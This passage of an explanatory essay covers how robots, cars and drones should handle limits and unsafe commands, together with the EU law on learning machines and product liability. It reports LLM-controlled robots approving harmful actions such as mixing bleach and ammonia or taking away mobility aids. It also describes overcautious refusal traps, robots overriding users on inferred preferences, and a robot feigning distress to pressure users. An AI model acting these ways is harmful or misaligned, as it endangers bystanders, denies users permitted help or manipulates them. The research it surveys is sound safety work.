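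The estimates favour a fixed ceiling, but they assume that the system detects the limit correctly. If a car misread a motorway limit as 50 km/h and the driver couldn't override it, the car could cause the kind of rear-end crash that Tesla warns about. Until detection is more reliable, ETSC's compromise is sensible. The car keeps to the limit by itself, and a driver who needs more speed presses the accelerator. Overrides are dangerous too, and one preceded a fatal crash in Texas. But the driver has to act at the time to use one.

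Since July 2024, EU law has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars. Drivers can override it or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. A driver can therefore use an offset to make a new Tesla exceed the limit while the car's speed assistance warns the driver about speeding.

### Ceiling, default and memory

The November change altered three parts of the design, and each affects different drivers.

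The ceiling restricts people who want to go as fast as the car allows. Tesla proposed 50% and RDW accepted it, but governments that could block EU approval then pushed it down to 10%. In a correctly detected 30 km/h zone, a car can now exceed the limit by at most 3 km/h instead of 15, which lowers its maximum kinetic energy from 2.25 to 1.21 times what it would be at the limit. This is a large improvement for pedestrians, and drivers lose little.

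Drivers don't need the remaining 10% to make up for inaccurate speedometers, because the software can control the car by its best estimate of its true speed. Speedometers may legally show more than the true speed but never less, so a car showing 33 km/h may really be going at 30. Medical emergencies don't require an offset either, because the driver can still press the accelerator. Sweden's original proposal, a ceiling at the legal limit, therefore seems better for streets where people walk and cycle. It would also fit the tighten-only rule, with the law setting the limit and the driver free to choose a lower speed.

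The default mostly affects people who never change their settings. If the default offset is zero, they keep to the detected limit. Euro NCAP applies the same idea to speed-limit displays, which earn points only if they are on at the start of every journey.

Whether the car keeps the offset between trips matters most for drivers who change it once. If the car kept it, someone who makes 500 trips a year and sets an offset on one hurried morning would speed on hundreds of later trips without deciding to. Resetting the offset to zero limits that decision to a single trip. This avoids the problem in Schwager and colleagues' learning system, which carried a driver's hurried speed over into the next drive. It won't stop a driver who is willing to set the offset on every trip.

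The offset also resets only when the car starts. A driver who sets 10% on the motorway still has it when they reach a village half an hour later. Tesla could cancel the offset whenever the limit drops to 50 km/h or less, so that anyone who wanted to exceed the limit there would have to set it again.

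## What should a robot do instead of complying?

A Tesla at its maximum speed offset won't go faster unless the driver presses the accelerator. A home robot has more ways to respond when its user asks for something a limit forbids, and some of them can be more dangerous than complying.

### Six responses in the corridor

Suppose the user asks the robot to bring coffee quickly while the child is in the corridor. The robot could respond in six ways, listed here from mildest to strongest.

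| Response | What the robot does | When it suits | When it adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply within the limit | Brings the coffee at 1 m/s instead of 1.5 | Only the speed is unsafe | The child is grabbing at the mug, so any speed is unsafe |
| Offer a safer alternative | Suggests a cup with a lid | Another plan meets the same need | The new plan puts someone else at risk |
| Warn and ask | Explains that the coffee is very hot and asks whether to bring it | The person who answers bears the risk | The user answers for the child, or answers too late |
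| Refuse with a reason | Stays in the kitchen and explains that the child is in the way | No safe version of the trip exists | The user rushes to fetch the coffee instead |
| Stop | Halts in the corridor | Standing still is safe | The child can reach the mug |
| Hand control back | Lets the user steer by remote control | The user is ready and can see more than the robot | The user can't see the child |

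The robot should normally choose the mildest response that keeps everyone safe. Here that usually means bringing the coffee at 1 m/s and telling the user why it is moving slowly. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for everyday interactions between people and robots, sensibly requires the robot to give only the reason that the evidence supports, and to offer an alternative or ask for help. The robot fails if it invents a cause or promises something it can't do. It must also ask before doing anything that would be hard to undo, such as throwing something away.

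Asking the user works well when only the user is at risk, as when someone who lives alone wants very hot tea. But a robot that asks the user whether to hurry past the child lets the user accept a risk on the child's behalf. Asking may also do harm in itself. Briggs, Williams and colleagues cite evidence in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that a robot that asks for clarification of a wrongful request, instead of rejecting it, can be a bad influence on the person who made it and on bystanders.

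Refusing a request may not remove the danger. If the robot won't carry coffee past a child, the user may hurry past the child with it instead. Using a cup with a lid would be safer.

A robot that stops beside the child should lift the mug out of reach. If a robot hands control to the user while rolling at 1 m/s, and the user needs three seconds to understand the situation, it travels 3 m with nobody controlling it. It should therefore stop before handing over control, and its safety filter should stay on while the user steers.

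### Grounds for rejecting a command

Early robots that could reject commands mostly did so because they didn't know how to carry them out or weren't able to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task. It may never have learned to use the coffee machine.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it. The kettle may be too heavy.
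3. Priority and timing: it can do it now. It may be helping the user's father out of a chair.
4. Social role: it has an obligation to the person who gave the command. A passing stranger can't send it on errands.
5. Permission: the task breaks no moral or social rule. Racing past the child with hot coffee would.

The last two conditions matter most for third parties. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot rips a board from the neighbour's fence. The robot has the skill and strength to do this, and it works for the contractor, but it has no permission to take the neighbour's property.

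Briggs and Scheutz built these checks into a small humanoid robot. When a person told it to walk forward while it stood at the edge of a surface, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the command, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked when told again.

The promise was a good reason to proceed, because only the robot was at risk and the person could keep their word. In the corridor, a hurried user might falsely claim to be holding the child, so the robot should check with its own sensors before it speeds up. It would also need a threshold for how likely harm must be before an action counts as unsafe. Briggs and Scheutz's program treats an action as unsafe if it could possibly harm anyone, which is true of almost any trip with hot coffee.

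### What guide dogs learn

Briggs and Scheutz's robot judged one command at a time. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) takes a broader idea, intelligent disobedience, from guide dogs. Trainers teach a guide dog to disobey unsafe commands and sometimes to insist on a different course. If its handler tells it to cross the road when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is.

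*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes five steps by which a robot could do the same. The robot keeps standing goals, such as the handler's safety, interprets the handler's immediate command, and infers the plan behind it. It then checks whether that plan conflicts with its goals. If so, it asks for clarification, proposes another plan or, if necessary, overrides the command.

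A robot that infers the user's plan can object earlier. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot's handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't safely use. The robot proposes a different route before they reach it. The coffee robot could notice that the child has just sat down in the corridor and suggest waiting two minutes, instead of setting off and having to stop beside the child with a hot drink.

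The comparison with guide dogs works less well when a robot disobeys to protect a third party. The dog protects its handler, who would almost always agree with it if they could see the car. The user in the corridor may know that the child is there and still want the coffee quickly. Mirsky proposes studying disobedience first in settings where the robot and its user share objectives, which excludes this user. To justify disobeying the user, a maker has to appeal to the child's own claim not to be scalded.

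A robot could also disobey to take more risk. Mirsky suggests that a highly autonomous car might break its speed limit when a passenger has a medical emergency. But Mirsky warns that people could exploit this ability to get around a robot's safeguards, much as they trick chatbots by presenting harmful requests as fiction. For example, a passenger in a hurry could pretend to be ill. It would be safer to let robots disobey only to be more cautious, unless they can check that the emergency is real.

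An overly cautious robot can fail to complete the user's task. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a person who proposes actions and a robot that obeys or refuses. The robot gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless one. If every route to the desk goes past the child, who plays in the corridor all afternoon, the robot can refuse ten requests for coffee and gain ten points without delivering any. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap.

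They show that a person and a robot who both choose optimally will reach the goal if a safe path to it exists. This assumes that the surroundings don't change and that the robot always knows which actions are harmful. Their robot also cannot make suggestions. A real robot could escape many safety traps by proposing an alternative, such as asking the user to take the child into another room for a minute.

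### When the robot thinks it knows better

A robot might also disobey because it believes that its user has asked for the wrong thing. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to infer what the user wants and then acts on its estimate. They measured the benefit of inference as

autonomy advantage = average of (reward from the robot's action − reward from the user's order)

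An obedient robot always has an advantage of zero because it does exactly what it is ordered to do, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage. Milli and colleagues proved that the best inferring robot's advantage is never negative on average, and is positive if the user sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose a user prefers coffee to tea by 2 points but asks for tea by mistake on one morning in ten. An obedient robot brings the tea. A robot that has learned the preference brings coffee every day and gains an average of 0.2 points per morning over the obedient robot.

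The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the user cares about. Suppose the user makes no mistakes and asks for tea on mornings with a sore throat, when tea is worth 5 points more than coffee. A robot whose model ignores sore throats receives the same orders and still brings coffee every day. It now does worse than the obedient robot by an average of 0.5 points per morning.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still gained from inference. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

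They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether some set of preferences could explain each one on its own. With the right features, it should nearly always succeed, because a single order is easy to explain. If it often fails, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this removed much of the harm from missing features, though the test might not detect a missing feature that rarely matters.

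A robot should therefore give way easily when it objects only because of a learned preference. It can ask once whether the user really wants tea and then bring it. If the user tells it to slow down, it should do so immediately, even if it has learned that they like speed, because the user may have seen a child that the robot has not yet detected.

This case for obedience doesn't apply to the limit that protects the child. Milli and colleagues measured only the user's reward, so their result can't show that a robot should obey when obeying harms someone else. A robot that refuses because of a fixed limit also doesn't have to guess what the user wants. It can still refuse wrongly if it mistakes a coat for a child, but the user can correct that by moving the coat.

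### How well current robots refuse

All these responses depend on the robot recognising a harmful request. Many newer robots leave this to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested several of these models on instructions for robots.

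Lindahl (2025) reported for Carnegie Mellon that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. People who rely on these aids compare this to having their leg broken. Several models also accepted a plan to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. The approval of removing mobility aids is particularly worrying for home robots, because the command can sound like ordinary tidying.

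Those tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are better at refusing in writing, but much of the improvement disappears when they control a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup, which produces toxic gas.

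| What the model had to do | Share of requests refused for safety |
|---|---|
| Explain the task to a user in text | 73% |
| Plan the task for a robot in text | 84% |
| Write code to control a simulated robot | 25% |
| Move a simulated robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |

The researchers then ran six of the models on a real two-armed robot. When the models controlled the grippers' positions, they refused 18% of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

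Missing information can't explain most of the gap, because a list of the objects didn't help. In the real trials, some models misidentified what they saw, and two described a baby doll as a bag. Others identified the object but didn't work out what would happen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix the two chemicals in 18 of those 21. Models agreed to heat the can in 174 runs without ever mentioning pressure or explosion, although the same models cited these dangers in text.

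On the real robot, only 12 of 214 refusals came after the task had begun. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models check for harm at the start and rarely again. A robot that did this would miss a child who entered the corridor when the robot was already halfway along it.

The study used one wording for each task and fairly few trials per model. Stabbing the doll hurts nobody, so a model could reasonably do it. But the models refused the tasks involving the can and a battery in water in only 8 out of 254 real trials, which is hard to excuse.

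Written rules might help. In 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise undesirable robot behaviour. They generated its scenes partly from real images and hospital injury reports. They also used a program to write robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules that a model consults before it acts, and to revise the rules to cover exceptions. With the best generated constitution, a model's judgements matched the benchmark's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules.

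Nearly one judgement in six is still wrong, and a correct judgement in a test doesn't guarantee a correct action. A rule against heating pressurised cans might have helped Claude Opus 5.5, which usually identified a spray can but put it on the burner anyway. The rule wouldn't help a model that misidentifies a doll as a bag. A safety filter can limit speed and force even when the model misjudges the situation, but an ordinary filter can't distinguish bleach from water, so a home robot needs both rules and a filter.

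### How people react to a refusal

Makers have fairly reassuring evidence that customers will accept a robot's refusal when the danger is obvious. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) showed 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, ten written scenarios in which someone asked a robot to do something clearly risky, such as carrying a crate above its rated capacity for a supervisor. The robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and offered an alternative.

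Participants rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative. However, participants only read about the robots, and every refusal was justified. Someone whose own robot refuses a harmless request several times a day would probably be less forgiving.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to choose between complying, refusing, asking and suggesting alternatives. Under familiar conditions, their basic robot complied and caused harm on 1.7% of risky commands. This rose to 5.0% when the researchers removed the options to ask and to suggest alternatives, so having these options made the robot safer. With unfamiliar users and less reliable information, the basic robot refused almost twice as often but still caused harm on 9.9% of risky commands, which shows that refusing more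 often doesn't necessarily make a robot safer.

People also respond to refusals from real robots, though not always by dropping the request. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a small robot to knock down towers of cans. It objected to knocking down a red tower it had just built, showed signs of distress if they insisted, and obeyed after three repeated requests. Nearly all the participants who gave this order while other towers were still standing responded to the objection by sending the robot to another tower first. Roughly a third to a half ended the task before the robot stopped objecting.

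A robot can give in after a few requests when only a tower of cans is at stake, but if it did the same when asked to move fast past the child, the user would soon learn to keep asking. Showing distress is also a problem, because it pressures the user with feelings the robot may not have. Telling the user plainly about the child would be more honest.

In another experiment by Briggs and colleagues, 58 people watched videos of someone asking a robot either for a hint in a board game or whether there was money in another player's wallet. The robot replied with a rebuke or with a mild question, such as whether the person should be asking. Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the request for a hint, and it clearly made them like the robot less. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft a reply to the question about the wallet. A robot should therefore explain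 the limit calmly to a user in a hurry and save a sharp refusal for one who wants to scald a flatmate.

### Who may overrule the robot?

Robots will sometimes refuse by mistake, so people need a way to overrule them. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes different rules for overruling a refusal, depending on the robot's reason for refusing.

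| Why the robot refuses | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for people or things nearby | No |
| It could damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The robot has something more efficient to do | In an emergency |

The distinction between danger to the user and danger to others fits the earlier argument about risks people choose for themselves. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that workers near an industrial robot "cannot consent to, or override, the risk" the way its operator can.

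One of their own examples fits their scheme poorly. A robot guide refuses to let its blind owner cross because a driver is running a red light. They say the owner should have no power to overrule the robot, but their table would let the owner do so if no one else were in danger. Mill's example of the unsafe bridge suggests a way to reconcile the two. The owner doesn't know about the car, so the robot should hold them back until they do. If the owner understands the danger and still wants to take a risk that endangers no one else, the robot should normally let them.

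Letting users overrule ethical and legal objections is harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues would require the user to understand the violation and accept liability for it. But in one of their examples, a robot refuses to send fraudulent emails, and the user's acceptance of liability wouldn't protect the recipients. Whether a user can overrule a refusal should therefore depend more on who would be hurt than on the robot's reason for refusing.

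### The Texas crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. According to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving system and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street had a 30 mph (48 km/h) speed limit and ended at a junction. The car went straight across the junction and hit the house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h).

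Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he also said he had passed out, and his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The safety board hasn't yet determined the probable cause. The recorded pedal position shows what overrode the software, but not whether the driver meant to speed, mistook the accelerator for the brake or lost consciousness.

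A car that rejected the override could have prevented the crash in all three cases. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 13 m to stop from 30 mph and 70 m from 70 mph. Software with data on where the street ended could have cut the power while there was still room to stop. Even a 40 mph cap would have reduced the impact energy by about two-thirds.

But drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard, for example to avoid a truck or escape a wildfire. The software can also be wrong about things like the speed limit.

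Whether a general block saves lives depends on how often it would prevent a serious crash and how often it would cause one. Suppose drivers floor the accelerator a million times on residential streets. In 100 of those cases, a block would prevent a serious crash. In another 1,000, the driver is trying to escape danger, and the block would cause a serious crash in 5% of them. The block would then prevent 100 serious crashes and cause 50. If it prevented only 20, it would do more harm than good. We can't tell from one crash in Texas which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

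A narrower block is easier to justify, because drivers may have good reasons to go fast on an open road but hardly ever to accelerate towards a house. Starting in 2028, Japan will require new cars with automatic transmissions to suppress sudden acceleration from a standstill when there is an obstacle just ahead. The Texas car was already moving, so preventing a similar crash would require a system that works at higher speeds and detects obstacles much further ahead.

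Even this block needs an exception, because a driver trapped on a railway crossing may have to drive through the barrier. The car could warn the driver, cut the power and restore it if they release the pedal and press it again. Someone who had passed out couldn't do this, and someone who had confused the pedals would have a moment to notice. A driver determined to speed could still override the block, but the driver trapped on the crossing would lose only a second or two.

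Whether someone should be able to override a robot can also depend on who they are and whether the override would make the robot more or less cautious. Milli and colleagues think a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. In the home, anyone should be able to stop the coffee robot or push it aside, including a guest whose exit it is blocking during a fire. The robot should apply the same limit to any command to go faster past the child, no matter who gives it.

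## Who should set the limits, and who answers for harm?

Someone has to set the coffee robot's speed limit near the child. Lawmakers, standards bodies, the maker, the owner, the daily user and even a guest could each have a say. The owner and the daily user may be different people, for example when a woman buys a robot for her elderly father.

### Layers of authority

In one workable arrangement, each party can choose only among the options that the parties above it have left open. The table applies this arrangement to the corridor robot.

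| Who | Top speed | Contact force | Route | Manner of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Requires a safe maximum | Requires a safe maximum | Requires a defined area of movement | Requires the robot to explain its plans to its operator, where relevant |
| Standards | Describe how to test it | List maximum forces for parts of the body | Describe how to test obstacle detection | Cover warning sounds and lights |
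| Maker | Fixes the maximum near people | Fixes the maximum | Rules out stairs and sets minimum distances from people | Rules out threats and sets a default tone |
| Owner | May lower it | May lower it | May close rooms | May choose the language |
| Daily user | May choose any speed up to the limit | May ask for a gentler touch | May choose among the open routes | May choose the tone |
| Guest | May slow or stop the robot nearby | May refuse contact | May send it away from them | May ask it to be quiet |

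Limits on speed and force follow the tighten-only rule, so nobody below the maker can raise them. A guest's requests should expire when the guest leaves. Otherwise, one nervous visitor's request could keep the robot slow for the user long after the visit.

An owner should have authority over the robot but not over the person it serves. The woman may bar the robot from the cellar stairs, but if her father can make his own decisions, she shouldn't use its settings to stop him from having hot tea.

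In a factory, the robot's owner is an employer and its daily user is a worker, who may find it hard to object. Fant-Male and Pieters (2025), in *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, examined 80 studies of such robots and found little discussion of ethics and safety. They warn that workers may feel pressed to let an employer use their personal data. In one study they describe, experienced workers were happy to set a robot's speed and distance themselves, while novices preferred the system to choose. Workers in another study wanted a say in which tasks the robot took over, instead of leaving that to a foreman or a program. Employers could reasonably give them that say, but some limits should bind both sides, such as the EU's ban on software that recognises workers' emotions.

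### EU rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains the most direct rule on learned behaviour. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires the maker to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in a risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" by the machine or its operators if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

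This goes further than a rule that only allows limits to be tightened, because it also forbids a change that seems cautious but shifts danger to someone else, such as keeping the robot so far from its user that it passes too close to the child. The regulation protects any "exposed person", meaning anyone in the danger zone, so it protects a visitor as much as the buyer.

The Machinery Regulation sets further duties for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to develop after sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the maker must ensure that these records last a year.

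The rules on certification may matter even more. An outside body has to assess any safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Otherwise, the maker can do the assessment alone if the machine isn't on the regulation's lists of riskier products. A robot that learns its user's tastes but has a fixed safety filter may therefore avoid an outside assessment, which gives makers a good reason to keep the filter separate from whatever the user teaches.

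It's less clear whether the regulation covers a robot in a private home. It excludes cars and many household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. A maker could argue that a coffee robot is such an appliance, although the argument would be weak for a robot built for nursing homes. An excluded home robot would still have to meet the EU's general rules on consumer products, under which makers must consider a product's learning functions when judging its safety. But those rules lack the explicit ban on dangerous changes.

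Current methods for letting robots learn after sale may not satisfy that ban on their own. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems don't explicitly check whether an update removes safety-critical abilities. Until such checks exist, a fixed filter is the easier way to comply.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Union changed these rules before they began to apply. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents, which are especially useful for a robot that changes in its owner's home.

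The idea came late in the negotiations and remained contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. Supporters wanted to spare makers two overlapping assessments of the same machine. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the idea leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and there is no record to show why.

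The delay alone is a weak objection, since the AI Act's requirements for AI in other products, such as toys and lifts, also start in August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, also notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. But the critics are right that machinery now depends on a text the Commission has yet to write. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), lawmakers were also still considering a separate proposal in June 2026 on digital documents and common specifications for machinery and other products.

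### What the robot standards add

The law requires a safe maximum speed but doesn't give a number. Makers usually consult standards to choose one. Standards are voluntary, but a machine that follows a standard officially listed by the EU is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces around them. The new edition includes material from a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. That specification set maximum forces for different parts of the body, including 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kg) for steady pressure on the chest and 65 newtons (roughly 7 kg) on the face. Some of its limits came from pain tests on 100 healthy adults, so a maker can't assume they are safe for a toddler or a frail person.

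ISO 13482, from 2014, applies better to the corridor case. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, machines that physically assist people and machines that carry them. It requires makers to consider wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, but leaves many numerical limits to the maker's risk assessment.

In practice, the maker often chooses the numerical limit. Because the maker also wants to sell a fast robot, an outside check would be valuable, but standards don't yet help much with robots that learn. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no officially listed standard under the Machinery Regulation dealt with AI.

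### An injury at the corner

Suppose the woman buys her father a coffee robot in the EU in 2027. At first it takes the corner at the end of the corridor wide, so it can see anyone behind the wall from 0.8 m away. It travels at 1 m/s and needs 0.45 m to stop, given the earlier figures for its braking and reaction time. The father finds the detour annoying and keeps steering the robot closer to the wall. After 25 corrections it has learned to cut the corner, so it can't see a person behind the wall until they are 0.3 m away. It hits a visitor at almost 0.8 m/s, and she falls and breaks her wrist.

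The safety filter worked as designed, but it accounted only for people the robot could see. At 0.75 m/s the robot would have stopped in time. The maker could have made the robot slow down whenever its view was blocked, no matter how often the father corrected its route.

The visitor's best claim is against the maker, under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It holds makers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. Anyone injured can claim, not only the buyer. The visitor has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

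A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. In the directive's explanatory recitals, the Council of the EU says the standard is what the public at large may expect, so the father's taste for short cuts doesn't lower it. A warning in the manual doesn't make a defective product safe. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

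The visitor may not have to prove the defect directly. A court must presume one if she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The Machinery Regulation's ban on dangerous learned changes is such a rule, if the regulation covers the robot. A court must also presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The robot's logs could therefore decide the case. The Product Liability Directive has its own disclosure rules, even if the maker objects that the Machinery Regulation requires those logs only for official inspections.

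The maker would have several possible defences, most of them weak:

- The robot was safe when it left the factory. This defence fails if the defect is due to software within the maker's control, which includes software the maker is able to update. If the robot learned offline and the maker could no longer update it, the defence would be stronger. The visitor could reply that the real defect was there from the start, because the robot could always unlearn a safe route.
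- Nobody could have discovered the defect. That is hard to argue here, since a robot that learns from corrections will predictably learn to cut corners. The directive also lets countries remove this defence.
- The father taught it to do this. His part in the accident doesn't reduce what the maker owes the visitor.
- The father accepted responsibility in the terms of use. A contract can't limit the maker's liability to an injured person.

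The visitor's own carelessness can reduce her compensation. If her losses were €20,000 and a court held her 25% to blame for running round the corner, she might receive €15,000. The father's compensation could also be reduced if the robot had injured him, since his corrections helped cause the accident. The law therefore treats a risk that users create for themselves differently from one they create for a guest.

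Whether a claim against the father succeeds depends on national law, and usually on whether he was careless. The case for carelessness would be stronger if he had seen earlier near misses at that corner or if the robot had warned him that visitors would be at risk, and weaker if he thought each correction applied only to a single trip.

The daughter would rarely be liable for carelessness just because she owned the robot. A court would ask whether she had refused a safety update, ignored her father's reports of near misses or switched off a warning. Some countries also impose liability without fault. In France, it can fall on the person who has the use, direction and control of the object that caused the harm. That might be the father, who directs the robot every day, even though his daughter paid for it.

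If the maker pays the visitor, it may be able to recover part of the money from the father under national law. If a court held him responsible for 30% of the €20,000, the visitor could still collect the full amount from the maker, which could then try to recover €6,000 from him. This protects the visitor well because she doesn't have to work out who taught the robot what before she is paid.

The Product Liability Directive covers products first supplied or put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026, and older rules still apply to earlier ones. But if continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the Council of the EU would treat it as newly supplied when the change happens. A visitor could therefore argue that the new rules cover an older robot, although everyday learning that the maker had planned for might not count as a substantial change.

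National laws are also uneven. Germany's new law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The Commission proposed separate AI rules for claims based on carelessness in 2022 but later withdrew them. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Without such rules, a visitor's claim against the father could succeed in one country and fail in another.

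### DJI returns a limit to its users

In the European dispute over speed offsets, governments pressed a maker to tighten a limit, but the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, loosened one of its own. For about a decade, its software had stopped drones from flying in restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot obtained permission to unlock them. On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, and replaced its own maps with official ones from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

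DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible for obeying the rules and that the FAA doesn't require makers to block flights. US rules now require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps authorities find offenders. DJI added that waiting for permission had delayed legitimate flights, including those of emergency services. Such delays are a serious drawback of limits set by makers, since a fire crew may need to fly a drone where a hobbyist shouldn't.

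Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, criticised the decision, citing substantial evidence over the years that automatic blocking had contributed to aviation safety. The timing also drew attention because four days earlier a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. That collision happened under the old system, so it shows that blocking didn't prevent every dangerous flight, but it doesn't show that warnings are as effective as blocking.

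The evidence on what followed is poor. The FAA counted 411 illegal drone flights near airports in the first quarter of 2025, up 26% from 326 a year earlier. But reports of drones are often unverified, many drones come from other makers, and the change took effect on a DJI drone only after its owner updated the software. A wave of drone sightings in New Jersey in late 2024 may also have made people more likely to report drones. Europe could provide a better test, because DJI introduced the change there in stages, starting in a few countries in January 2024. Researchers could compare incidents in countries that switched early with those in countries that switched later.

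DJI's defence also combines the decision to use official maps with the separate decision to replace blocks with warnings. Using official maps was an improvement, since a regulator has a better claim than a company to decide where people may fly. But DJI could have used those maps and kept the blocks, with instant unlocking for verified emergency crews. A warning is enough for a careless pilot who didn't know about the airport, but it won't stop one who knows and doesn't care, and the people aboard nearby planes bear most of the risk.

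### Rules for the AI models inside robots

A robot controlled by a general-purpose AI model is also subject to the rules of the company that made the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, puts some of OpenAI's own rules first, and nobody else can override them. The instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model come next, followed by the user's. Defaults such as tone come last, so users can easily change them. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly lets a business restrict what the model does and lets users adjust it within those restrictions. It also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

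This resembles the table, with the robot's maker in the developer's place. But the fixed prohibitions mostly concern catastrophes. For something like carrying coffee quickly past a child, the model relies on its general judgement about harm, and Sun and colleagues' tests showed how unreliable that judgement can be when a model controls a robot. A plain-language robot constitution could add more specific rules, but it would still depend on the model to apply them.

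The treatment of bystanders is a more basic difference. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people who aren't its users, but to treat their instructions as information rather than orders. This makes sense for a chatbot, which shouldn't obey a command hidden in someone's email. But a robot that treated a visitor's "stop" only as information could injure her while deciding whether to comply. Visitors should therefore be able to stop the robot with a control that doesn't depend on the model. The Machinery Regulation already requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode.

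### Can makers misuse safety?

A company that controls a robot's limits could use safety as an excuse to control the robot's owner. It might block independent repairs, or disable the robot if the owner stops paying for a subscription. The tractor maker John Deere has defended restrictions on its repair software partly by citing safety and emissions. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company in January 2025, accusing it of forcing farmers to use its dealers for repairs.

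Liability can also make a company too cautious. Suppose a faster setting would be worth €50 a year to each of 10,000 owners, or €500,000 in total, and would add €20,000 a year in minor property damage. If the maker must pay for the damage but can't charge for the setting, it will lose money by offering it.

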